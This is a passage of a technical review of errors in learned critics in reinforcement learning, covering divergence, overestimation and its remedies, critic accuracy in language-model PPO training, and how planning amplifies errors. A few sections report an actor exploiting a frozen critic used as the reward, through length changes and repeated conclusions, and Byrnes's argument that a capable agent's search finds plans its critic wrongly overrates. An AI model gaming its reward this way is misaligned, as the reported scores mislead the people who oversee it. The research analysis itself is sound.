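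In Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample, which has seven states in the slides' version, the critic's weights grow without limit even if training updates all the states at once, using exact averages instead of samples. Noise and a shortage of data therefore cannot be the cause. A bigger network would not help either, because the critic can already represent the true values exactly.

A critic's training can diverge when it combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data. The usual rule is that any two of these are safe together, but it does not always hold for neural networks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the rule and gives the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that used bootstrapping and a neural network but learned from its own games. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) splits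 the condition for stable training into an off-policy part and a nonlinear part. A critic that is nonlinear in its weights can violate the nonlinear part even on its own policy's data. TD-MPC2 combines all three ingredients, since its planner picks the actions while its critic learns the values of a separate policy network. It is therefore at risk of divergence, though many agents with all three train well.

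### What theory guarantees

The strongest guarantee applies to a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Each round of exact Bellman updates multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, an error of 10 shrinks to at most 3.5 after ten rounds. With such a table, Q-learning, which bootstraps from the highest-scored next action, converges to the best policy's values if the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate falls suitably.

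A linear critic estimates values as a weighted sum of fixed features and learns the weights. Temporal-difference training on the policy's own data makes it converge, with a known bound on its final error. By contrast, *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes linear Q-learning as unstable in general, while Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, prove that its weights stay within a bounded region. These results are compatible because the second applies only when the agent collects data by favouring the actions that its current critic scores highly while still trying all the others. Baird's example of instability does not meet this condition, because its data are collected without using the critic.

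A critic's values can stay bounded, and even converge, without being correct. Gallici and colleagues point out that if training converges, it must do so at a point where the average update is zero, but the value error there need not be zero.

### Overestimation

Q-learning can also overestimate values, even when it stores them in a table, because its targets use the highest of the critic's estimates. The highest estimate can be too high on average even when each estimate is correct on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is −1 only if both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With ten actions, all the errors are negative only once in 1,024 cases, and the average of the highest estimate rises to 0.998.

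*ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower limit on this bias for a small test problem with k actions and reward noise of size σ. After n episodes, the expected overestimation is at least of the order of

σ √(k log k) / √n

so it grows with the number of actions, and the limit halves only when the agent plays four times as many episodes.

Bootstrapping then passes the bias back to earlier states. For example, each state in a row might have ten actions that all lead to the next state with a reward of 0, and the critic's estimate for each action might have an independent error of +1 or −1, with equal probability. The highest estimate in the last state is then 0.998 on average. With γ = 0.9, the state before it receives 0.9 × 0.998 through its targets and adds 0.998 from its own errors, for a total of 1.90. The bias is 2.70 one state earlier and approaches 9.98 far from the end. With γ = 0.99, it approaches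 99.8, although every true value is 0. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) describes the same repeated increase in general terms. Real training averages out some of the errors, so the actual bias is smaller than in this example.

When an agent has a separate actor, training makes the actor choose actions that the critic scores highly. The next action in the critic's target therefore tends to be one that the critic overrates, even though most such agents have no explicit maximum in their targets. *A Pontryagin Method of Model-based Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Actor-Critic* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a world model can make this worse. The actor moves towards unrealistic situations that the critic overrates, the model predicts poorly there, and its predictions bias the critic further.

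### A critic that fitted its targets

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured critic error in PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms that, like DreamerV3, favour actions that turned out better than the critic had predicted. On a simulated two-legged walker, the critic's predictions closely matched its training targets, even on data it had not trained on, but they were off by about 50 per cent when compared with the returns the policy went on to earn. The targets were inaccurate because they were built from the previous critic's estimates, so matching them closely did not bring the critic to the true values.

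Ilyas and colleagues also examined the gradient, the direction in which training changes the actor's weights. Standard implementations estimated it from about 2,000 steps of experience, and these estimates correlated poorly with a reference gradient computed from ten million steps. The correlation weakened on harder tasks and later in training, and was sometimes zero or negative.

The agents still improved. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the critic, rewards fell by almost an order of magnitude, so a critic that was 50 per cent wrong was far better than none. One reason the agents improved despite this error is that these algorithms use the critic mainly as a baseline, which they subtract from the returns to reduce noise. A poor baseline makes updates noisier, but in the basic method it does not change their average direction. An actor that directly maximises its critic's score lacks this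 protection, so the same error could harm it more.

A follow-up, *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023), treated the problem as one of poor optimisation. The method periodically copied the critic, added small random changes to the weights of half the copies and large ones to the rest, and kept whichever version had the lowest error on a batch of experience. Value predictions, gradient estimates and returns all improved, which suggests that some of the error came from critics stuck at poor settings of their weights. But for algorithms that bootstrap, the selection test uses the same kind of target as training, so it cannot detect an error present in both sets of targets.

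### Target networks

No training rule can supply a transition that is missing from the data, so the standard remedies address the other causes. The most common remedy is a target network, which is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. TD-MPC2 updates this copy gradually, while other agents keep it fixed between periodic refreshes. Both versions are meant to weaken the feedback that arises when updating the critic also changes the target it is trained toward.

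In the example with w and 2w, a frozen copy doesn't prevent divergence. If γ is 0.99 and the copy holds the second state's estimate at 20, the first state's target stays at 19.8, so w climbs to 19.8 and stops. When the copy refreshes, the second state's estimate becomes 39.6 and the target becomes 39.2, so w starts to climb again. This repeats with every refresh, and w still goes to infinity.

*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) shows when target networks succeed with linear critics. It considers an idealised procedure that fits the frozen targets completely before each refresh. If that procedure passes a certain stability test and the learning rate is small enough, every sufficiently long refresh interval leads to the same solution, with no leftover error from the target network. The w and 2w example fails the test because each complete fit multiplies w by 1.98.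 Even when the procedure passes, the solution satisfies the Bellman equation only within the critic's limited set of features, so it may differ from the true values.

Other guarantees rely on a second safeguard. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* shows that a version of linear Q-learning with a target network and truncated estimates is stable up to an approximation error. *Periodic Regularized Q-Learning* (2026) hypothesises that regularisation alone would not be enough, and proves that combining it with periodic refreshes gives convergence.

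A target network delays learning because the critic always learns from old estimates. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, show the trade-off between speed and reliability in a grid world and a lunar-landing game. With short intervals between refreshes of the target network, training sometimes failed entirely. With medium intervals it was fast at first and then levelled off, and with long ones it was slow but reliable. Early in training the estimates are so far off that even a rough Bellman update improves them, but later updates must be more precise. Weissmann and colleagues therefore recommend lengthening the interval as training proceeds, and prove that this beats any fixed interval when the values are stored in a table. The interval grows slowly, doubling after about 100 refreshes at γ = 0.99.

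*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) keeps the delay but trains mostly on transitions where the old and current estimates agree. On ten Atari games, this raised the median peak score by 38 per cent and added less than 4 per cent to training time. The interval matters less in some designs. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) trained a critic on targets spanning several steps, and performance on a simulated walker stayed largely stable for intervals from 20 to 10,000 updates, declining mildly at the longest. Such targets depend less on the frozen estimate, which may explain the stability.

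### Paired critics

A target network does little to reduce the bias from taking a maximum. Double Q-learning addresses that bias by training two critics and using one to choose the next action and the other to score it. In the example with two worthless actions, the first critic still picks the action it overestimates, but the second critic's error on that action is independent, so the score averages 0 instead of 0.5.

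In practice, the second critic is rarely independent. Double DQN, a popular version for neural networks, trains only one critic and uses its target network as the other. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two critics that shared most of the network's layers, each learning from the other's scores. Overestimation fell in 42 games and performance improved in 47. The standard aggregate score rose by 31 per cent, while training took 11 per cent longer.

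Making the networks more independent reduced the bias further but didn't improve the agents. Two entirely separate networks often underestimated, took 25 per cent longer to train than Double DQN, and beat it by only 23 per cent. When each network also had its own store of experience, the estimates fell further and performance dropped sharply. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that overestimation can help or harm depending on the situation. This is unsurprising, because adding the same error to every action's value doesn't change which action the actor chooses.

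Agents with continuous actions commonly use the lower of two critics' scores instead. If the first critic chooses between the two worthless actions and the target takes the lower score for the chosen action, the bias changes from +0.5 to −0.25 on average. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) proposes a less crude correction, with a target based on an expectile loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than errors in the other.

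### Ensembles and pessimism

Some designs train many critics and treat disagreement among them as a sign that their estimates are unreliable. The critics should roughly agree where they have seen plenty of data. Where they disagree, the agent can take the lowest score or subtract a penalty. This is meant to reduce overestimation in unfamiliar situations, an error that two critics trained on the same data may share. Gu and colleagues name two drawbacks, which are the extra computation and penalties that distort the critic until the policy becomes too cautious.

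Schoch and Ryll (2026), in *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies*, chose a milder version for a robot planner. At each update, one randomly chosen member of the ensemble learns from the average of the other members' estimates. They chose the average as a compromise between the most pessimistic estimate and the most optimistic one. When the robot acts, the planner can also give the critic less weight where the members disagree.

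Training methods that hold a critic or actor close to a fixed dataset can also cause problems when the agent later learns from live experience. *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) studied agents trained this way and found that many got worse as soon as the live learning began. In two test environments this happened even when the dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy from, so missing data cannot be the whole explanation. When the weights were moved in a straight line from the original agent to the retrained one, rewards often fell before they rose.

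One remedy shapes the critic's score so that it rises towards actions that are likely in successful recordings. Agents trained this way made the transition smoothly on all six benchmark tasks. On four of them, they lost 34 to 58 per cent less total reward during retraining than agents trained with the best alternative.

### Longer-horizon and Monte Carlo targets

A target that includes more real rewards depends less on the critic's estimate. If the target covers n steps, the estimate at the end is multiplied by γⁿ. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that training converges when n is large enough, even with all three ingredients of the deadly triad. In the two-state world where the second state leads back to itself, the first state's target becomes 2γⁿw, and training is stable if γⁿ is below one half, which requires at least 69 steps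 at γ = 0.99.

Monte Carlo targets use the full observed return, which removes bootstrapping and the bias it spreads. Marchesini and Amato note that training on these targets converges to a local optimum even for neural networks, a guarantee that does not generally extend to bootstrapped targets. However, Monte Carlo targets are noisy, because a full return depends on every chance event along the trajectory.

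Old data is also a problem, because a recorded sequence contains the actions of the policy that collected it, and its rewards may be weak evidence of how well the current policy performs. Schoch and Ryll report that multi-step targets become sensitive to stale data when the policy is updated infrequently or the store of experience is small. A model-based agent can avoid this by imagining new sequences with its current actor, as Dreamer does, but then the world model's errors accumulate with every imagined step. Gu and colleagues find such methods very sensitive to rollout length.

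One proposed solution is to remove the critic. The agent works backwards through the world model to compute how each action affects the rewards in a short imagined rollout, then uses this to improve the actor directly. This method matched or beat the alternatives on most of the control tasks tested. But unless the designers supply a reward for the final state, nothing after the end of the rollout affects the actor, even though valuing the distant future is the main reason to have a critic.

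### Normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard average and spread for each input. This limits how much an update for one state can change the estimate for another, which is the feedback in the w and 2w example. Gallici and colleagues prove that layer normalisation, combined with a penalty on large weights, can make temporal-difference training converge without a target network, even on off-policy data. The proof applies to a critic with one normalised hidden layer and weights that stay within fixed bounds.

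They also tested their algorithm, PQN, on Baird's counterexample, where it converged but versions without the regularisation failed. On Atari it was competitive with much more complicated methods and trained up to 50 times faster than the traditional deep Q-network. The penalty has a drawback, however. Lee observes that earlier regularised methods converge to the solution of a modified problem, not the original one.

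Researchers disagree about which kind of normalisation to use. Gallici and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which averages over a whole batch of inputs, made PQN worse. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *XQC*, found that it improved a different algorithm. They measured the condition number of the critic's loss, which is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. When this number is high, a learning rate that is safe in one direction is far too slow in another. On a simulated trotting dog, batch normalisation reduced the condition number about tenfold, and designs with lower condition numbers tended to earn higher returns.

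Differences in implementation may explain part of the disagreement. A critic processes the current state for its prediction and the next state for its target, and the two kinds of input can have different averages. XQC puts both into one batch. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-examined PQN and found that batch normalisation's success depends on whether the network uses running averages or the current batch's averages when it acts and when it computes targets.

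### Classification losses

The last remedy replaces the critic's usual squared-error loss with a classification loss. Under squared error, larger errors cause larger updates, so a few wildly wrong targets can disrupt the whole network. *Start Classifying* (2026), which applies a classification loss to critics for language models, divides the range of possible values into bins and has the critic give a probability for each. Training spreads the target over the nearest bins in a bell-shaped curve and moves the critic's probabilities towards that curve. The critic's estimate is the average of the bins' centres, weighted by probability.

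Palenicek and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's outputs never exceeds √2, whereas the gradient of the squared error is unbounded. Together with batch normalisation and a fixed size for the weights, the loss gave XQC the best sample efficiency across 70 control tasks. On the 55 tasks that did not use camera images, XQC had about 4.5 times fewer parameters than its closest competitor. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar combination and adds prediction tasks to help the network when rewards are rare.

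Classification losses may have a second benefit. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) proves that a critic's average absolute error gives a tighter bound on how far its policy falls short of the best one than its average squared error does. It also proves that classification losses fit the absolute error more closely.

The designers must choose the range of values in advance, and the critic cannot represent values outside it, so XQC rescales the rewards to keep returns within the bins. The loss limits how far one bad target can move the critic, but it does not correct the targets. If they are consistently too high, the critic will still learn values that are too high.

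## Measured critic errors in language-model training

A critic's error is unusually easy to measure in language-model training. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. In the work below, the reward usually comes only at the end, and is 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the true value of a partial answer is the probability that the current model will finish it correctly.

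A language model can resume from any partial answer, whereas a robot cannot easily return to the middle of a task. Researchers can therefore measure the critic's error by having the model finish the same partial answer many times and comparing the average reward with the critic's estimate. If 64 of 256 continuations succeed, the true value is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.03.

This kind of training is usually model-free. The next state is the old text plus the chosen token, so a world model has nothing to learn, and the language model samples tokens without planning. The results are therefore evidence about the reward-to-critic gap, not about planners. Most of these critics learn from the final reward without bootstrapping, so the feedback problems described in the previous section cannot explain their errors.

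### Checking the critic step by step

In *VinePPO* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues measured the accuracy of critics trained with PPO. For a model with 7 billion parameters working on competition maths, they estimated the true value after each reasoning step from 256 continuations, and counted the critic as correct if it came within 0.05 of that estimate. Its accuracy started low and rose to only about 65 per cent. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same partial answer and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than the one-in-five rate expected by chance.

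Explained variance, a standard measure of critic quality, did not reveal the critic's errors. It is the share of the variation in returns that the critic's estimates account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. But a critic can score well just by predicting which problems the model can solve. Suppose a model solves half its problems 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent of the time. A critic that gives every step of an answer the same value, 0.95 or 0.05 depending on the problem, has an explained variance of 0.81.

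The critic's errors grew towards the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble ones the critic has memorised, while later steps are more varied.

VinePPO replaces the critic with the average result of nine continuations from each step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates and in about two-thirds of the time, although each update took up to twice as long. The two methods differ only in how they estimate values, so the critic's errors were slowing PPO down.

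### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026), Li, Yan and colleagues described a pattern in these errors that they call value flattening. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths and estimated true values at 19 points in each of 64 answers by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point. The true value often jumped from one point to the next while the critic's estimate barely moved, or moved the wrong way. As training went on, the critic got better at separating successful answers from failed ones, but its estimates varied less within each answer.

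The same thing happened in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. The true value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it. As the grid grew, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate. The training settings stayed the same, so the critic probably also had less training data for each square in a larger grid, and the test does not separate the effect of grid size from the effect of having less data per square.

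Li, Yan and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that every token in an answer has the same training target, the final reward R. If v(t) is the critic's estimate at token t, the average squared error over an answer splits into two parts:

average of (v(t) − R)² = (average v − R)² + variance of v(t) within the answer

The second part penalises any change in the critic's estimate during the answer. Suppose a partial answer has a true value of 0.5, a good step raises it to 0.9, and the answer succeeds. The correct estimates of 0.5 and 0.9 have an average squared error of 0.13, of which 0.04 is the variance penalty. A flat estimate of 0.7 would have an error of only 0.09.

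With unlimited data, the penalty would do no harm. If the next step is equally likely to raise the value to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, correct estimates have an average error of 0.17 over all answers, while a constant estimate of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. But the critic can learn about the jump only by comparing answers that begin the same way and end differently, and few long answers share much text.

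The other proposed cause is that neighbouring states differ by a single token, so the critic represents them almost identically. Training on every token then repeats nearly the same update many times and pulls their value estimates together.

The remedy, SP3O, trains the critic at only three points in each answer, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through, with a fourth at 95 per cent in long answers. The critic's squared error fell by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at the three main points. Average maths accuracy rose from 37.6 to 45.6 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 50.5 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model.

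Using fewer points cannot by itself explain the gain. Random points should reduce the variance penalty too, but in one of the paper's tests, training at three random points gave 36.6 per cent, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. The position of the points matters, and the end of the answer seems especially important. Adding the point at 95 per cent cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.3 to 1.1 per cent.

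### Tracking the change in value

In *TPPO* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tested only whether the critic's estimate moves in the right direction between two points in an answer. PPO's critic got the direction right 50.3 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 per cent at the last, no better than chance. In one answer, the true value fell by 0.99 when the model wrongly stated that an equation had only one solution, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

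Their remedy, Tracking-Value PPO, relies on Bayes' rule. If V is the probability of success, the odds are V/(1 − V), and each new token changes the logarithm of the odds by

log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ]

For example, suppose V is 0.5, so the odds are 1. If the next token is three times as likely in answers that succeed as in answers that fail, the odds rise to 3 and V to 0.75. Another such token raises the odds to 9 and V to 0.9.

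An ordinary critic estimates each value separately. The new critic outputs a number for each token and converts the running total into a probability. It still learns only from final outcomes, and nothing guarantees that its numbers match the true changes. Average maths accuracy rose from 34.6 to 41.6 per cent at 4 billion parameters and from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent at 8 billion.

The critic itself improved much less. When Wang and colleagues kept the actor fixed and trained only critics, the new design got the direction right 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent for an ordinary critic with the same loss. This small improvement could still add eight points of accuracy because, in the main experiments, PPO updates each token using the advantage, which is the final reward minus the critic's estimate. The level of the estimate therefore matters as well as its latest change. When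 the actor and critic trained together, the share of advantages with the correct sign was 15 to 20 percentage points higher with the new design than under PPO from the second checkpoint on.

The value-flattening and Tracking-Value papers share several authors and both use Qwen models, so they are not independent confirmations of each other. The VinePPO results came from a separate group using different models.

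### Dropping the critic

Many developers now train language models without a critic. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, describe as follows. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

its reward − the average reward of the group

When correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a group with two correct answers out of eight has an average of 0.25. Subtracting this average gives every token in a correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and every token in a wrong one −0.25. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. The group average is an unbiased estimate of the question's true value and does not depend on a learned critic, so critic errors cannot distort it.

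The drawback is that all the tokens in an answer share the credit or blame. A mistake at the end of a proof penalises all the sound reasoning before it. If every answer in the group is correct, or every answer is wrong, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from them. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, which may explain why such crude credit assignment works as well as it does. Dropping the critic also saves memory. In their experiments, the critic for the 7-billion-parameter model took 112 gigabytes.

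In maths tests by Li, Yan and colleagues, GRPO scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary PPO at 4 billion parameters and 0.6 points lower at 8 billion. The two methods with improved critics scored higher than GRPO at both sizes.

### Training the critic better

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, blame the way developers train critics and identify two problems at the start of training. The first is that critics usually begin by learning from the initial model's answers, few of which are both long and correct. For a 35-billion-parameter model, only 5 per cent of the initial answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62 per cent after 1,600 updates. A critic trained on the early answers could learn that long answers fail. The second problem is the critic's new output layer, which had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99 per cent of the gradient's squared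 norm in the first ten updates. The usual limit on gradient size then also shrank the updates to the rest of the network.

S3AC trains the critic on answers from models of varying strength, starts the output layer with very small weights, and raises the gradient limit from 1 to 10. It beat a modern version of GRPO at every size tested. The average score rose from 76.4 to 80.5 at 35 billion parameters and from 85.1 to 87.3 at 397 billion. Gains were smaller on two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Each update took 27 to 40 per cent longer.

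At 35 billion parameters, about 1.5 points of the gain came from using the critic to choose training questions of medium difficulty. The 397-billion-parameter run did not choose questions this way. Separate tests of the recipe also give mixed support. More varied training data raised the final score by 0.9 points, but the critic trained on it had also seen five times as many answers. Raising the gradient limit did not change the critic's final loss.

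Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found a different fault in the training data. Developers often discard answers that hit the length limit, because their rewards are unreliable. If the critic is not trained on these answers, it learns the average reward of finished answers only. Suppose finished answers earn 0.8 on average, but half of all answers hit the limit and earn 0. The critic then learns a value of 0.8, although the true value is 0.4. When Zhou and colleagues discarded such answers for both actor and critic, the reward for finished answers rose, but almost every answer began to hit the limit. EasyPPO keeps the unfinished answers for the critic and gives less weight to questions with highly variable rewards. In tests with 9-billion-parameter models and one run per method and task, its best scores were, in relative terms, 15 per cent higher than PPO's on coding, 2 per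 cent higher on maths and 9 per cent higher on search.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, attribute earlier instability to the actor's updates. They reviewed 74 of their own runs and counted a run as a failure if the randomness of the model's choices collapsed or grew out of control. When they made several updates on each batch of answers, 23 of 29 runs failed. With one update per batch, 8 of 45 failed, and none of the 25 runs with the largest batches did. The runs also differed in starting model, length limit and reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the updates. The results suggest that training with a critic can be stable, but a stable actor is not evidence that its critic is accurate.

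### How close the critics come to the true values

The critic in *Unlocking the Critic* was good at predicting which problems the model would solve. After 256 tokens, it ranked an eventually correct answer above an incorrect one 96 per cent of the time when the answers could come from different problems. When both answers were attempts at the same problem, it did so 53 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Its accuracy on these same-problem pairs rose to 60 per cent after 1,024 tokens and 84 per cent after 4,096.

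The weak early ranking may not be an error, because even an exact critic would rank the attempts near chance if the first 256 tokens hardly affect the outcome. Repeated continuations could show whether it is an error, but Li, Li and colleagues compared the scores with only one outcome per answer. The VinePPO and value-flattening tests did use repeated continuations and found that the critics missed real differences.

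Changes in the actor during training cannot fully explain these errors, since ordinary critics still got the direction of change right only about half the time when Wang and colleagues kept the actor fixed. These experiments show that critics in realistic training runs can learn which problems are hard long before they learn which steps help, though none shows that a critic would stay wrong with unlimited data.

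The evidence for this covers a narrow range of models and tasks:

| Source | Parameters | Tasks | Evidence about the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 1.1 and 7 billion | Maths | 256 continuations per step |
| Li, Yan and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | Maths, with general reasoning tests | 128 to 256 continuations per point |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 to 9 billion | Maths, number puzzles, scientific coding | 128 continuations per point |
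| Zhou and colleagues | 9 billion | Coding, maths, search | Explained variance and gradient size |
| Shen and colleagues | 1.5 to 397 billion | Maths, science, reasoning about images | Average returns per question, explained variance, examples |
| Li, Li and colleagues | 4 billion | Maths | Final outcomes, including rankings within a problem |

The continuation tests described here used maths problems and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues report that their critic's estimates follow the average returns of different questions and rise at sensible moments in two example answers. These results are encouraging, but the VinePPO critic also had a high explained variance and still ranked steps at close to chance. Larger critics may do better, since the 397-billion-parameter critic had a lower training loss than the 35-billion one, but the larger critic also trained on more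 data.

### A frozen critic as the reward

In ordinary PPO, the checking program supplies the reward, which limits the harm a bad critic can do. *Unlocking the Critic* removes this safeguard with Reward-Free Policy Optimization, which trains a critic on 563,200 checked answers, freezes it, and uses its score at the end of each new answer as the reward. This makes the critic a learned reward model, so its errors become part of the intention-to-reward gap, and the actor can learn to exploit them.

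The critic gave longer answers lower scores, even among answers to the same problem with the same outcome. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, answers became 73 per cent shorter within 100 updates. The reward rose to 0.70 above the true success rate, and accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points.

Li, Li and colleagues then tried subtracting an estimate of the length bias, and also tried a binary reward that is 1 if the length-corrected score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting model scored 21.2 per cent.

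| Reward | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program (ordinary PPO) | 25.0 | 21.7 | Almost none |
| Critic's score, uncorrected | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
| Critic's score, corrected for length | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |
| Yes-or-no reward, mean of three runs | 25.7 | 21.2 | At most 13% |

Training with the corrected score produced the best result of all, and later the worst. By the end of that run, a typical answer stated its conclusion 68 times, up from about twice at the start, and nine in ten answers contained unfinished reasoning. Yet the critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout, so checking the average would not have revealed the problem.

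The yes-or-no reward held up better because an answer already above the threshold gains nothing from a higher score. Across four test sets, one of these models averaged 41.1 per cent after 300 updates, compared with 41.8 for ordinary PPO and 40.0 for the starting model. Ordinary PPO had gained only 1.8 points, which left little room for a difference. The reward also became less reliable during training. At first, the share of answers it accepted exceeded the share that were correct by at most one percentage point, but by update 300 the excess was about five points.

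In AC2, Wen and colleagues replace the final reward with a critic's score while the critic is still learning, but only on problems where its recent error is small. The model continues a partial answer for up to 10,000 tokens, and the critic scores the result. On a quarter of these problems, the model still finishes its answers so that the researchers can keep measuring the critic's error. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 20.6 per cent on olympiad proofs, compared with 18.5 per cent for GRPO, and passed GRPO's best score using 2.5 times less computation to generate text. Progress stalled early when the critic's error was not checked on each problem.

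## How planning amplifies a critic's errors

A plan can score highest because it is good or because the critic overrates it, so the plan a planner chooses tends to be overrated. The same selection effect inflates training targets that use the highest of several estimates. In a planner, it also affects the agent's actions, even after the critic has stopped learning.

### How the error grows with the number of plans

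Suppose the true values of the available plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A noisy critic adds an independent error, drawn from the same bell curve, to each plan's value. Another critic has a blind spot: it scores 999 plans in 1,000 exactly right, but gives the remaining plan, a disaster worth −10, a score of +10. The critic with the blind spot looks better on a standard accuracy test, with a root-mean-square error of 0.63 compared with 1 for the noisy critic.

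| Plans compared | Noisy critic: winner's score | Noisy critic: winner's true value | Blind spot: chance of choosing a disaster | Blind spot: winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 512 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 40% | −2.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | Almost 100% | −10.0 |

With the noisy critic, about half of the winning plan's score is error. The overestimate grows as the planner compares more plans, but the winning plan's true value grows too, so more search still helps. With the critic that has a blind spot, more search helps only up to a few dozen plans. Beyond about 250 plans, the planner does worse than picking a plan at random. TD-MPC2 samples 512 plans in each round and shifts its sampling towards high-scoring plans over six rounds, so it searches harder than a planner that samples 512 plans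 once.

### The agent's search as an adversary

Byrnes makes a similar argument about much more capable agents in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. An agent that can invent new technology has options unlike anything in its past, or in history, and its critic may wrongly give some of them excellent scores. Inputs designed to fool a network are called adversarial examples, and in Byrnes's scenario the agent finds such inputs to its own critic just by looking for good plans. The agent would consider the resulting plan a brilliant, unconventional solution, even though people would see that it exploits an error.

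Byrnes doubts that engineers could easily fix the problem even if they could reproduce it, because nobody knows how to make networks reliable on inputs that are both very unfamiliar and selected for extreme scores. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, goes further and argues against building any agent that aims at high evaluations.

The critic with the blind spot illustrates Byrnes's worry that a stronger search makes rarer errors matter. In making this argument, he doesn't say how common such errors are or how hard they are to find. Experience can correct some of them. If the coffee robot tries an overrated route and spills the cup, the low reward brings down the critic's estimate of that route. But if a plan's failure is irreversible, the correction comes too late.

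An obvious response is to penalise unfamiliar plans, so that the agent prefers options like those its critic has learned from. Byrnes thinks this is the start of a promising research direction but doesn't know how to make it work. The simplest versions would severely impair the agent's ability to learn new things, connect ideas and do research, and research is the reason many people want such an agent.

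Byrnes was stuck on a similar problem in an earlier post, *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*. He supposed that engineers had built a circuit that detects when the agent is confused. The confusion might mean that the agent's basic concepts no longer fit the world, or only that it has misunderstood something about proteins. Byrnes was not sure what should happen when the circuit detects confusion. He suggested watching for confusion about a few safety-critical concepts, such as corrections from a supervisor.

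A penalty on uncertainty may be less crude than a penalty on novelty. The agent can reduce its uncertainty by learning more, so it has a reason to investigate a promising new plan before acting on it. But the penalty works only if the agent can tell where its critic is unreliable, so it would not apply to errors the critic makes confidently.

### Overestimation in TD-MPC2

Lin and colleagues measured how much TD-MPC2's critic overestimates returns on four simulated robot tasks. They compared the critic's average estimate at the start of a task with the average discounted return over 100 episodes. The learned policy network chose the actions in those episodes, without the planner, because the critic is meant to predict that network's returns.

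| Task | Numbers the agent must choose at each step | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid slide (walking over slopes) | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid run | 61 | 2,159% |

On humanoid running, the critic's estimate was nearly 23 times the true value. Lin and colleagues measured the error at the start of each task because bootstrapping passes errors back to earlier states, where they build up. The average error over all states might have been lower.

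The percentages are also large because the policy network scores so low. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) trained TD-MPC2 on the same running task, and it averaged 136 points with its planner but only 8 with the policy network alone. An estimate that is far too high for the policy network may be much closer to the planner's score.

### Why the errors persist

Lin and colleagues trace the overestimation to a mismatch between the planner and the policy network. It arises in four steps:

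1. The planner chooses the robot's actions, so the recorded data show the results of the planner's choices.
2. The critic's training targets use the next action that the policy network would choose. Where this differs from the planner's choice, the data may contain no result for it, and the critic has to extrapolate.
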